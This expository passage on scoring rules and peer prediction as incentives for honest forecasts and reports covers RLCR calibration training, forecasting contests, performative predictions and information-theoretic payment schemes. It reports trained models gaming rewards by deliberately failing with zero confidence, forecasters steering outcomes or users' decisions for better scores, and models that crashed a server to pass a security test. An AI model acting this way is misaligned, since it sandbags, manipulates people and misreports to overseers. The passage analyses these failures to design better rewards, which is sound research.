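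Damani and colleagues prove that the incentive to be correct is preserved if and only if, at every confidence level, the extra forecasting loss from being right instead of wrong is no larger than the reward for a correct answer. With the Brier loss, this extra loss is 1 − 2q, where q is the stated confidence, so it never exceeds 1. With the log score, it has no upper limit, so increasing the reward for a correct answer reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. For example, at 5 points per correct answer, a model with less than about a 2% chance of success would still have a higher expected score if it failed deliberately than if it made an honest attempt.

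### What happened in training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on HotpotQA questions and mathematics problems. Each HotpotQA question requires facts from two paragraphs, and the researchers removed one or both from two-thirds of the training examples so that the model often had good reason to be unsure. The mathematics problems had numerical answers that a program could check. To measure calibration error, the researchers sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size.

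| Test questions | Reward in training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| HotpotQA | Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | None | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Mathematics | Right or wrong | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.17 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point and greatly reduced calibration error. The comparison slightly favours RLCR, because the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards had no practice stating its confidence and nearly always gave a figure above 0.9. A second model, trained separately to judge that model's answers, cut the calibration error to 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.10 on mathematics, where its Brier loss of 0.15 was slightly better than RLCR's. RLCR had a clearer advantage on unfamiliar material.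 When the HotpotQA-trained models were tested on six other sets of questions, calibration error was 0.21 for RLCR, 0.24 with the separate judge and 0.46 for right-or-wrong training alone. An error of 0.21 is still large. The theorem describes the best possible behaviour under the reward, and a model need not behave that way on tasks it wasn't trained on.

The predicted cheating also appeared, but not in every experiment. When Damani and colleagues removed the correctness term and trained on the Brier loss alone, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated with zero accuracy. They also tested the log version of RLCR on a guessing game with five options, in which the model saw at most five earlier draws and could give an invalid answer. The model trained with the log version gave the invalid answer at zero confidence nearly every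 time, while the one trained with the Brier version kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time. On HotpotQA, however, the log version did not collapse, and reached 59.5% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.07. The model had not learned the exploit there, but the reward still contained it, so the protection was weaker than that of a reward without one.

### Five proper rules, five different forecasters

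If the model only forecasts outside events, it cannot raise its score by failing on purpose, and all strictly proper rules have the same best strategy. In August 2026, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues tested whether this makes the rules interchangeable as training rewards in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, using GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

They built 8,041 yes-or-no questions from news events between July 2024 and January 2026, such as whether a named candidate would win an election. For each question, the model saw only news published before a cutoff date. They trained on 7,076 questions and tested on the other 965, taking five forecasts for each. Besides the log and Brier scores, they used the spherical score and two scores from the "beta" family, which lets the designer choose where on the probability scale errors matter most. Beta(8,8) gives the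 most weight to errors in forecasts near 50%, and Beta(2,8) to errors in lower ones.

The last column of the table shows AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't.

| Reward in training | Log score (higher is better) | Brier loss (lower is better) | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5585 | 0.1861 | 0.1099 | 0.7248 |
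| Log | −0.5132 | 0.1653 | 0.0434 | 0.7407 |
| Brier | −0.5185 | 0.1648 | 0.0568 | 0.7511 |
| Spherical | −0.5273 | 0.1680 | 0.0538 | 0.7353 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.5223 | 0.1677 | 0.0449 | 0.7372 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.5536 | 0.1731 | 0.0954 | 0.7366 |

Since 28.5% of the test events happened, a forecaster who gave 28.5% every time would have a calibration error of zero and a Brier loss of 0.204. The untrained model was less well calibrated but had a lower Brier loss, because its forecasts better separated the events that happened from those that didn't. Training with the log or Brier reward roughly doubled the gap in Brier loss between the model and the constant forecast.

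Turtel and colleagues trained only one model per rule for this comparison, so the small differences may be due to chance. When they repeated the log and Brier training three times each, the log-trained models had slightly lower average Brier loss (0.1651 against 0.1662), reversing the order in the table, and average AUC was identical. The log-trained models were still better calibrated. In a statistical breakdown of the errors, the Brier-trained models consistently drew more information from the news, while the log-trained models had less bias and less random variation.

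Rules with the same optimum can produce different forecasters because they penalize the same mistake by different amounts. The penalty depends on how sharply Savage's curve bends between the forecaster's belief and the report. Suppose one forecaster believes 5% and reports 1%, while another believes 60% and reports 50%. The Brier score penalizes the first by 0.0016 and the second by 0.01, about six times as much. The log score penalizes the first by 0.041 and the second by 0.020, about half as much. Beta(8,8) penalizes the first by only about a billionth of a point and the second by about 0.015.

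These differences can matter when training is limited or optimisation is imperfect, even though an honest forecast is best under every rule. Turtel and colleagues trained for 200 steps. At each step, the model made eight forecasts per question, and training shifted it towards those that scored above the group's average. A rule that barely distinguishes 1% from 5% gives almost no signal when all eight forecasts are that low. Most of the events did not happen, so this may be partly why Beta(8,8) did worst on three of the four measures.

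Turtel and colleagues treated any forecast below 0.1% as 0.1%, and any above 99.9% as 99.9%, which stops the log score from falling below about −6.9. This keeps a single bad forecast from dominating training, but it also gives all forecasts beyond each limit the same score, so a model whose estimate is 0.1% can report zero without changing its score.

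## When does a proper scoring rule stop protecting honesty?

A proper scoring rule protects honesty only if the forecaster wants a high expected score and can raise it only by forecasting well. Contest prizes break the first condition. The second fails when forecasters can influence the outcome, alter the record of it or choose which questions to answer. The resulting manipulation sometimes misleads the people who use the forecast, and sometimes leaves the forecast accurate but damages something else.

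### Contests with a single prize

A proper scoring rule can stop protecting honesty when a prize depends only on who has the better score, because a forecaster can then gain by differing from rivals, even if their forecast becomes less accurate. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two forecasters compete on one event, and the one with the lower Brier loss wins a prize. The first believes the event has a probability of 0.8, and the second reports 0.9. If the first reports 0.8, they win only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a probability of 0.2. If they report 0.95, they win whenever it does happen. Their expected Brier loss rises from 0.16 to about 0.18, but their chance of the prize rises from 20% to 80%.

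In a forecasting contest, the best forecaster may have no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest on an event with a true probability of 0.5. A forecaster who reports 0.5 against rivals at 0.1 and 0.9 loses whether or not the event happens. *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) proves that when enough contestants share the same beliefs, they all forecast 0 or 1 in equilibrium. If the probability of rain is 0.7, about 70% of them forecast certain rain and the rest forecast certainty of no rain. Averaging the reports gives roughly the right probability, but relying on the winner's forecast is badly misleading.

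Winners of real contests have described doing this. Andrew Landgraf won the 2017 college basketball prediction contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions. He modelled the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) quotes the winner of another contest in 2022, who also structured his answers to maximise his chance of winning. The same paper points out that rankings of language models can go wrong without any such intent. If many models with different biases forecast questions that all depend on one election, the top-ranked model will probably be one that was overconfident in the right direction.

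Luck matters less in longer contests. According to *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), a forecaster whose probabilities are off by 10 percentage points has a 16% chance of beating a perfect forecaster over 100 questions, but only 2% over 400. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that, contrary to a common assumption, honesty is not always the best strategy even in a long contest, because a strong leader gains by making overly cautious forecasts.

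Suppose a contest covers 12 independent events, each with a favourite that has a 90% chance. One expert knows the favourites, and the other contestants know nothing and report 0.5 throughout. If the expert honestly reports 0.9 for each favourite, they win the prize unless four or more favourites lose, so their chance of winning is 97.4%. If they report 0.7, they win unless five or more favourites lose, and their chance rises to 99.6%. But their expected Brier loss per event also rises, from 0.09 to 0.13, so the user gets worse forecasts from the best-informed contestant. With 32 events, the honest expert would win more than 99.9% of the time and could gain little by hedging, but Monroe and colleagues prove that the incentive to hedge never disappears. They also find a case in which two contestants report roughly what they believe, because each has a real chance of winning and is unsure enough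 about the other's forecasts.

### Awarding the prize by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner by a deterministic rule can make honesty strictly best. Such a rule has only finitely many possible results, while a forecaster can choose from infinitely many probabilities, so some false reports must do as well as the true one. Their solution is a lottery called ELF, for Event Lotteries Forecasting. With n contestants, contestant i wins with probability

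1/n + (1/n) × (Rᵢ − the average R of the others),

where R is a proper score between 0 and 1, such as one minus the Brier loss. Contestants can't control the other scores, so the only way to improve their chance of winning is to improve their own expected score. In the contest between 0.8 and 0.9, the first forecaster now has a 50.5% chance if honest and 49.4% after exaggerating to 0.95. The lottery also works for people who dislike risk, since a higher chance of the prize is better for everyone.

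However, ELF often gives the prize to someone other than the best forecaster. With n contestants, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so the best of 100 forecasters wins at most 2% of the time. If the events are independent and contestants believe they are, the organiser can instead hold one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough events, the best forecaster is then nearly certain to win, but the number needed can be enormous.

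Frongillo and colleagues' 2021 paper gives a formula for how many events are enough. With 100 contestants, about 410,000 events guarantee a 90% chance of picking someone whose accuracy is within 0.1 of the best. If everyone were honest, choosing the highest score would need only about 1,400. The 2017 basketball contest had 442 entrants and the equivalent of 2,278 yes-or-no events. Frongillo and colleagues also offer a compromise, a random draw whose odds change smoothly with the contestants' scores. It allows small misreports but rules out large ones, and the number of events it needs grows no faster with the number of contestants than it would if everyone were honest.

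A forecaster may also care about when the reward arrives. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) examines forecasts of when something will happen, such as the start of a war or a recession. Organisers typically score these forecasts after the event, so an early event brings an early reward. Suppose a forecaster gives early occurrence a 30% chance and values a late reward half as much as an early one. Under the Brier score, they do best by reporting 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7), or about 46%. Hoga and Lehmann find strong evidence of this distortion in tournament data, and conclude that existing forecasts of timing probably overstate the chance of early occurrence.

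### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast of high inflation can lead people to buy goods early and push prices up. Researchers call forecasts that affect their own outcomes *performative*. The theory of proper scoring rules has excluded them since at least 1956, when McCarthy explicitly assumed that the forecaster cannot influence the event.

Suppose that when a forecaster reports q, the event's probability p becomes 0.2 + 0.5q. The only self-consistent report is 0.4, since it makes the probability 0.4. The expected Brier loss, p(1 − p) + (q − p)², simplifies to 0.2 + 0.1q.

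| Report | Resulting probability | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The forecaster does best by reporting 0, even though the event then happens with probability 0.2. The inaccuracy adds 0.04 to the loss, but the report also makes the event more predictable, which cuts the unavoidable part of the loss from 0.24 to 0.16. The user gets a false forecast. The report also lowers the event's probability from 0.4 to 0.2, which is good if the event is a bank run and bad if it is an economic recovery.

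The push can also go the other way. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper's AI system that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers who use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. In the paper's model, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent, meaning that publishing one makes the probability of a run equal to the forecast. The Brier score rates 10% and 90% equally, with an expected loss of 0.09 each. The best-scoring report is that a run is certain, which makes its probability 94.6% and the expected loss only 0.054. A forecaster who cares only about the score would therefore make a bank run likely, even though an honest forecast of 10% was available.

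Oesterheld and colleagues show that this problem affects every strictly proper rule. Under mild conditions on how the world responds, the report with the best expected score is almost never self-consistent. They also limit how wrong it can be. For a yes-or-no event under the Brier score, the gap between the report and the resulting probability is at most

s × |q − 0.5|,

where s is the most that the event's probability can move per unit change in the report. In the example, s is 0.5 and q is 0, so the limit is 0.25 and the actual gap is 0.2. If forecasts have little influence, the error is small.

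For two outcomes, a designer can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as they like. The incentive to manipulate depends on the slope of Savage's curve (the expected score of an honest forecaster), while the penalty for inaccuracy depends on how sharply the curve bends. An exponential curve can bend sharply everywhere relative to its slope. But keeping the error below one percentage point when s is 0.5 requires a curve that penalizes a small mistake near 2/3 about 4,000 times as heavily as the same mistake near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with such a guarantee must have stakes that vary exponentially, which makes such rules impractical for paying people and probably for training models.

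With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the forecaster's influence is small, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to it. In 948 simulations with five outcomes and random linear responses, the Brier-optimal forecast was on average a distance of 0.10 from the resulting probabilities.

These results concern a forecaster that takes its own influence into account. In the example above, a model that repeatedly retrains on outcomes, treating each batch of data as fixed, settles at the honest forecast of 0.4 instead. If it starts at 0, the event happens 20% of the time, so the model moves to 0.2, then to 0.3, 0.35, and so on toward 0.4. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways a model could still come to exploit its influence, including choosing between forecasts by their expected scores and competing with other models for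 survival.

### Audits and fixed pay

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds an audit that is more likely to catch larger misreports. In the running example, suppose the expected penalty is (k/2)(q − 0.4)², where k is the severity of the audit. The best report becomes 0.4 − 0.1/k, which is 0.3 when k is 1 and 0.39 when k is 10. Stricter audits bring the forecaster closer to honesty, but Chan proves that no finite penalty eliminates misreporting while a strictly proper rule also rewards predictability, unless the honest probability is exactly 0, 0.5 or 1.

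Chan therefore proposes paying the forecaster a constant amount and using the audit as the only incentive. With fixed pay, the forecaster earns nothing extra by making the event more predictable, and honesty minimises the expected penalty. But the audit must be able to detect departures from the honest probability, which is what the user wanted to learn. Fixed pay also gives the forecaster no reason to become better informed, and Chan leaves open how an audit could penalise an algorithm.

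### Forecasting the result of each choice

If a forecast influences the outcome only through the user's decision, the user can ask for a separate forecast for each possible decision. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) give the example of Covid-19 infections in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. If a forecast of many infections leads a government to impose social distancing, the distancing prevents them and the forecast turns out wrong. If a forecast of few infections leads the government to do nothing, infections spread and that forecast is wrong too. Separate forecasts of infections with and without distancing can both be correct.

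Proper scoring rules don't guarantee honest conditional forecasts, even though these forecasts have a correct answer. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm in which a user chooses between action A, which succeeds half the time, and action B, which succeeds a quarter of the time. If the forecaster reports this honestly, the user picks A and the expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the forecaster claims that A succeeds only 20% of the time, the user picks B and the expected loss falls to 0.19, because B's result is easier to predict. The lie halves the user's chance of success, but the forecaster's record looks excellent because the forecast for B is accurate and nobody tests the one for A.

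Boeken and colleagues prove that, if forecasts can influence decisions in arbitrary ways, no ordinary scoring rule reliably rewards correct conditional forecasts, except trivial rules that give the same score whatever happens. One of their two solutions scores the forecaster on how well the user's decision turns out, then adds a proper score too small for the forecaster to gain by causing a worse decision. In the example, the proper score must vary by less than 0.25, the difference between the two success rates. This solution requires the user to measure success and know the smallest difference in expected benefit between any two actions.

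The other way is to remove the reward for predictability. The user collects several outcomes for each action taken, estimates how much of the loss came from unavoidable uncertainty, and subtracts that amount. Honest forecasts then have an expected loss of zero whether the outcome is easy or hard to predict. The forecaster no longer gains by steering the user to B, but a lie about A still goes unpenalized unless the user sometimes tries A.

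Hudson's solution uses two forecasters, each of whom earns their own proper score minus the other's. A more predictable outcome raises both scores equally, so neither gains from steering the user. For each action, the user believes the more favourable of the two forecasts. Suppose both forecasters falsely put A's success at 20%. If one switches to the honest 50%, the user chooses A, and that forecaster's expected Brier loss is 0.25, compared with 0.34 for the other. Hudson assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities and proves that, in any equilibrium, the user chooses the best action and both forecasts for it are honest.

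Hudson also trained small neural networks in a simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Under an ordinary score, the networks learned to steer the decision-maker towards predictable actions, and the decisions stopped improving. Under the competitive score, the decisions kept improving, even when the two forecasts differed.

### Control over the record and the questions

A forecaster who can alter the record of what happened can get a perfect score without knowing anything about the event, by forecasting "no" and recording the outcome as "no". An honest forecaster who knows the event's probability p expects a Brier loss of p(1 − p), so tampering reduces the expected loss by at most 0.25 points per question, when the outcome is most uncertain. AI systems sometimes have this kind of access, like the models in Hamin and Edelman's report that crashed a server to pass a security test.

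Altering the record doesn't change the event, but it misleads anyone who trusts the forecast or the record. A forecaster who predicts that a project will fail and then sabotages it has made an accurate forecast but damaged the project.

People can also corrupt the evidence that others rely on. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) describes a dubious 2017 poll by Delphi Analytica that showed the musician Kid Rock leading Senator Debbie Stabenow. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a bet on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before closing the day at 70. Delphi Analytica denied that it existed to move markets, but anyone who bet that the price would recover could have profited. The false signal harmed bettors and people who used the price as a forecast, without affecting the election result.

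Forecasters who submit only honest forecasts can still improve their average score by avoiding hard questions. Sempere and Lawsen prove that someone with an average Brier loss of 0.09 should skip every question whose probability lies between 10% and 90%, even if they know the probability exactly, because the expected loss would be above their average. Users then get no forecasts from the best forecasters on the most uncertain questions, and the leaderboard partly measures who chose easy ones.

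Adding up each forecaster's scores relative to the other forecasters' creates the opposite incentive, to answer every question by copying the crowd. If two people forecast 0.2 and 0.6, a third who forecasts their average of 0.4 gets a Brier loss 0.04 lower than their average loss, whether or not the event happens. The copied forecast adds no information, and many such copies make the crowd's average slower to respond to news.

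The length of time for which a forecast counts can matter as much as the choice of question. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, averaged each forecaster's Brier loss over the days a question was open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening after two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year and closes as "no". If the event happens, the first two weeks determine the whole score, but if it doesn't, they count for only 2/52 of it. A forecaster who believes 10% therefore does best by reporting

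0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) ≈ 74%

for the first two weeks and then zero. Sempere and Lawsen found a pattern consistent with this in the site's forecasts of whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021, which started too high. They doubt that the forecasters were doing it deliberately.

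## Why can altering a report not raise the information it shares with another?

Proper scoring rules don't help when no outcome will settle the question, as with most reviews and summaries. Peer prediction can still work, and its strongest guarantee depends on the data processing inequality.

Suppose again that two summarisers separately read the same news articles and label each one "good" or "bad". Each gets a good impression of half the articles, and their impressions agree 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, each is right about 89% of the time.

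### Early peer prediction

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) begins with a weakness of paying people to agree. Someone who has a bad experience with a highly rated eBay seller still expects the next buyer to have a good one, so a reward for agreement encourages them to hide the bad experience. In the paper's example, a product is equally likely to be high or low quality, and a buyer likes it with probability 85% if its quality is high and 45% if low. A buyer who dislikes the product should still think there is a 54% chance that the next buyer will like it, so a false "good" is more likely than an honest "bad" to match the next buyer's experience.

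Their scheme turns each report into a forecast of another buyer's report and scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule. A report of "bad" becomes a 54% forecast that the other buyer will say "good", and a report of "good" becomes a 71% forecast. Under the log score, a buyer who disliked the product expects a score of −0.69 from an honest report and −0.75 from a false one. The honest report has the higher expected score because it produces the forecast the buyer believes.

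The evaluator must know all these probabilities beforehand, and honesty is best only if the other buyer is honest too. The scheme can also pay more for useless reports than for honest ones. Suppose the evaluator treats each summariser's verdict as an 80% forecast that the other's verdict will match it, and pays the log score of that forecast minus the log score of a 50% forecast. A match then pays ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47, and a mismatch pays ln(0.2/0.5), or −0.92. Honest summarisers average 0.193. If both always write "good", they earn 0.47 every time, and neither can gain by changing their verdict while the other doesn't.

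In *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) show that, for two-valued signals, a carefully chosen scoring rule and a small change to the payments can make honesty pay more than any other equilibrium. The evaluator must know the probabilities, and one signal must be more common than the other. They also describe an experiment by Alice Gao and colleagues on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, in which workers told the truth more often for a flat fee than for peer-prediction payments. The task took little effort, and nobody had told the workers that honesty was an equilibrium, so the result may not hold for harder work or better-informed participants.

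Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum (2004) does not require the evaluator to have prior knowledge. Each participant answers a question and also forecasts how others will answer it. An answer earns more if it is more common than others forecast. For example, if 30% of people answer "yes" and a randomly chosen participant forecast 20%, "yes" earns ln(0.3/0.2), or 0.41, while "no" earns ln(0.7/0.8), or −0.13. This favours honesty because people who hold an opinion expect others to underestimate how common it is. However, Prelec's proof assumes infinitely many participants who share the same initial beliefs.

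In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh avoided rewarding empty agreement by paying two people for how often they agreed on the same question, minus how often their answers to different questions agreed. Honest summarisers earn 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, and a pair who always write "good" earn 1 − 1 = 0. If everyone's signal is right at least half the time, no combination of strategies pays more than honesty.

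### From log scores to shared information

Kong and Schoenebeck showed that all these schemes pay honest participants for some measure of the information in their signals. The log score shows this most clearly. Someone who has not read an article can do no better than a 50% forecast of the other summariser's verdict, which has an expected score of −0.693. After reading it, they can make an 80% forecast, which raises the expected score to −0.500.

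The gain of 0.193 is the Shannon mutual information between the two impressions, measured with natural logarithms. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that, for any two signals, the average improvement in log score from using one to predict the other equals their mutual information. The individual payments of 0.47 and −0.92 are therefore noisy but unbiased estimates of the mutual information, as long as both summarisers are honest and the evaluator's forecasts are correct.

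Shannon information belongs to a larger family, called f-mutual information. For a pair of reports x and y, let

r(x, y) = P(x, y) / [P(x)P(y)].

This ratio compares how often the pair occurs with how often it would occur if the reports were independent. The f-mutual information is

I_f(X; Y) = Σ P(x)P(y) f(r(x, y)),

where the sum covers all pairs and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. If the reports are independent, every ratio is 1 and the total is zero. Choosing f(t) = t ln t gives Shannon information, and f(t) = ½|t − 1| gives TVD-MI.

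In the example, each of the four possible pairs of verdicts would occur 25% of the time under independence. Each matching pair actually occurs 40% of the time, so its ratio is 1.6. Each mismatching pair occurs 10% of the time, so its ratio is 0.4. All four ratios are 0.6 away from 1, which makes TVD-MI equal to 0.30. (Kong and Schoenebeck omit the factor of ½, so on their scale it would be 0.60.)

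The next table shows what happens when one summariser changes strategy and the other stays honest.

| Strategy | Verdicts that agree | TVD-MI | Shannon information | Dasgupta–Ghosh payment | Accuracy of altered verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80% | 0.30 | 0.193 | 0.30 | 89% |
| Reverse 10% at random | 74% | 0.24 | 0.120 | 0.24 | 81% |
| Always "good" | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Always the opposite | 20% | 0.30 | 0.193 | −0.30 | 11% |

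### Why altering a report loses information

The data processing inequality applies when a summariser chooses a report using only their own impression and independent chance. It holds because any such strategy replaces the old ratios with averages of them.

Suppose one summariser reverses 10% of verdicts at random. A report of "good" now comes from a good impression 90% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time. Its ratio with the other summariser's "good" becomes

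0.9 × 1.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 1.48.

The ratio for a mismatching pair becomes 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.52. Both ratios are now closer to 1, and TVD-MI falls to 0.24.

The same thing happens with any number of possible reports. Each new ratio is a weighted average of the old ratios for the impressions that could have produced the new report. Since f is convex, its value at an average is never more than the average of its values. Adding up all the pairs gives

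I_f(altered X; Y) ≤ I_f(X; Y).

Always writing "good" averages the ratios 1.6 and 0.4 equally, giving 1, so the report shares no information. Reversing every verdict moves the same ratios to different pairs, so the total stays the same.

The information strictly falls if f is strictly convex and the strategy sometimes gives the same report for two impressions that imply different forecasts of the other person's report. TVD-MI lacks this guarantee because its f, ½|t − 1|, consists of two straight lines. For example, suppose one summariser finds the news bad in half the articles, good in a quarter and excellent in a quarter. The other summariser, who uses only two labels, writes "good" for 20%, 75% and 85% of these articles respectively. If the first summariser stops distinguishing "excellent" from "good" in the reports, Shannon information falls from 0.197 to 0.193, but TVD-MI stays at 0.30,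 so the summariser's pay does not fall.

### Honesty as a dominant strategy

The proof allows Y to be any report the other summariser chooses to make, so honesty is a dominant strategy if each person's pay equals the f-mutual information between their reports. For example, if the other summariser reverses 10% of verdicts, an honest summariser earns 0.24 under TVD-MI, while one who also reverses 10% earns only 0.192. Honesty is not a dominant strategy under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme. If the other summariser reverses every verdict, an honest summariser earns −0.30, while one who also reverses every verdict earns 0.30.

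Kong and Schoenebeck also prove that when an honest participant starts lying, nobody's expected pay rises. But honesty may only tie with other strategies. For example, if the other summariser always writes "good", every strategy earns zero. The theorem also doesn't cover participants who coordinate on something other than the signal in the model, such as an article's length.

The scheme rewards the effort of reading only if other people are reading too. If a summariser skips half the articles and tosses a coin for those verdicts, TVD-MI falls to 0.15. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that, for any f-mutual information, partial effort earns no more than a proportional share of the full payment, so the best choice is to read either everything or nothing. Suppose the effort of reading an article is equivalent to losing 0.10 of payment. Reading earns 0.30 if the other summariser reads everything and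 reports honestly, but if they read a quarter of the articles and guess the rest, it earns only 0.075, which doesn't make up for the effort. A summariser also gains nothing by starting to read when nobody else does.

### The need for many questions

Kong and Schoenebeck's theorem assumes infinitely many questions, which lets the evaluator learn exactly how often each pair of reports occurs. It also assumes that, before receiving their signals, participants can't tell the questions apart and have the same beliefs about each one, and that they see the questions in an independently random order.

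With only two articles, paying summarisers the measured TVD-MI can reward one of them for reading nothing. The measured value is 0.5 if each summariser writes one "good" and one "bad", and 0 otherwise. Two honest summarisers both do this 34% of the time, so the value averages 0.17. If one reads nothing and always writes one "good" and one "bad", the value is 0.5 whenever the other's two verdicts differ. This happens half the time, so the average rises to 0.25. The inequality holds for the true frequencies, but two articles are far too few to estimate them reliably.

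Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment avoids this problem because it needs only one shared question and a separate question from each person. When the honest signals are positively correlated, these three questions are enough for an unbiased estimate of the information the signals share. The guarantee is weaker, though, because honesty is an equilibrium but no longer a dominant strategy.

### Why honesty cannot beat relabelling

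Reversing every verdict leaves TVD-MI at 0.30, although someone who takes the verdicts at face value is now right only 11% of the time. A different formula would not fix this, because no scheme can guarantee that honesty scores higher than an agreement to relabel unless the evaluator has prior knowledge of the signals. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) prove this in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* by comparing situations that produce identical reports.

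Suppose one archive contains 70% good news and another contains 30%, with the corresponding error rates swapped. Honest verdicts on the first archive look exactly like reversed verdicts on the second, and vice versa, so an evaluator who sees only the reports must pay the same in each case.

If honesty always earned more than reversal, honest summarisers on the first archive would earn more than those who reversed their verdicts. But reversed verdicts on the first archive look like honest verdicts on the second. Those would have to earn more than reversed verdicts on the second archive, which look like honest verdicts on the first. Honest summarisers on the first archive would therefore have to earn more than themselves, which is impossible.

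Prior knowledge can help an evaluator tell honest reports from reversed ones if the labels are not interchangeable. An evaluator who knows that 70% of the articles are good news has reason to suspect reports with only 30% "good" verdicts. If good and bad news are equally common and equally easy to recognise, even full knowledge of the probabilities doesn't help, because honest and reversed reports look the same. A few trusted checks against the articles would still reveal whether the labels are reversed.

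Kong and Schoenebeck consider relabelling a tolerable weakness because it takes as much effort as honesty and would require participants to coordinate. This defence works better for some schemes than for others. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, a lone summariser who reverses every verdict earns −0.30. Under TVD-MI, the same summariser still earns 0.30 without anyone's cooperation, so someone who wants to mislead readers can do so without being paid less.

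### Information that readers do not need

A report can also keep most of the information it shares with another while losing everything its readers want. Suppose each summary states the verdict and whether the article came out in the morning or the afternoon. Half the articles come out in each period, the two summarisers always agree on the time, and the time is unrelated to the verdict.

| What one summary contains | TVD-MI with the other full summary |
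|---|---|
| Verdict and time | 0.55 |
| Time only | 0.50 |
| Verdict only | 0.30 |

Dropping the verdict makes the summary useless to an investor but lowers its score by only 0.05, while dropping the time lowers the score by 0.25 and does the investor no harm. Both changes are consistent with the data processing inequality. The inequality compares a report only with altered versions of itself, so it does not ensure that the more useful of two altered versions scores higher.

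Participants can add shared detail that helps nobody, so Robertson and Koyejo treat the correlations they found between TVD-MI and quality as evidence only for the types of text they tested.

### Information that readers cannot use

Encryption makes a report unreadable to anyone without the key, but a reversible code preserves all its Shannon information. With a fixed key, it is simply relabelling with a very large set of labels. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that depends on what the reader can do. Let V be the set of prediction rules available to the reader, and let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest expected log loss the reader can achieve when using X to predict Y with one of those rules. The usable information is

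I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where H_V(Y) is the lowest expected loss without X. If V contains every possible rule, this equals Shannon information.

Suppose a summariser replaces each verdict with two coloured dots. Matching dots mean "good" and different dots mean "bad", and a coin toss decides the first dot's colour. The dots still share 0.193 of Shannon information with the other summariser's verdict. But a reader who can see only one dot learns nothing about the verdict, so the usable information is zero. Turning the dots back into a plain verdict raises the usable information to 0.193.

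Processing a report can therefore create usable information, even though it cannot create Shannon information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the same distinction to the internal representations of neural networks, where a network can encode information in a form too complicated for a simpler model to extract. The distinction also matters for scoring. A language model that estimates shared information may not be able to extract all of it, so rewriting a report can raise the model's estimate without adding Shannon information.

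In a blog post, Nottingham objects that such examples take the processing method for granted. Someone who tries every possible key needs to know the language to recognise the correct text, and a neural network learns from a great deal of other data how to extract useful features. This is a good reason to account for what learned processing requires, but there is still a difference between a report that a particular reader can use and one that they can't.

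Usable information also doesn't measure the harm done to a trusting reader. Its average is never negative because the definition allows the reader to ignore the report, but it can be negative for individual predictions. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes these as cases where a model would have done better without the input. Readers who trust reversed verdicts would do better without them most of the time, since they don't know to ignore or reverse them.

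### When losing information means losing quality

Kong and Schoenebeck prove that altering a signal cannot improve an ideal reader's expected forecast under any proper scoring rule. An ideal reader knows the summariser's strategy and can use everything in the report. This rules out an improvement, but the forecast might stay equally good. A strict loss of shared information guarantees a strict loss of quality under the following conditions:

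- The summariser alters the report using only their own signal and independent chance.
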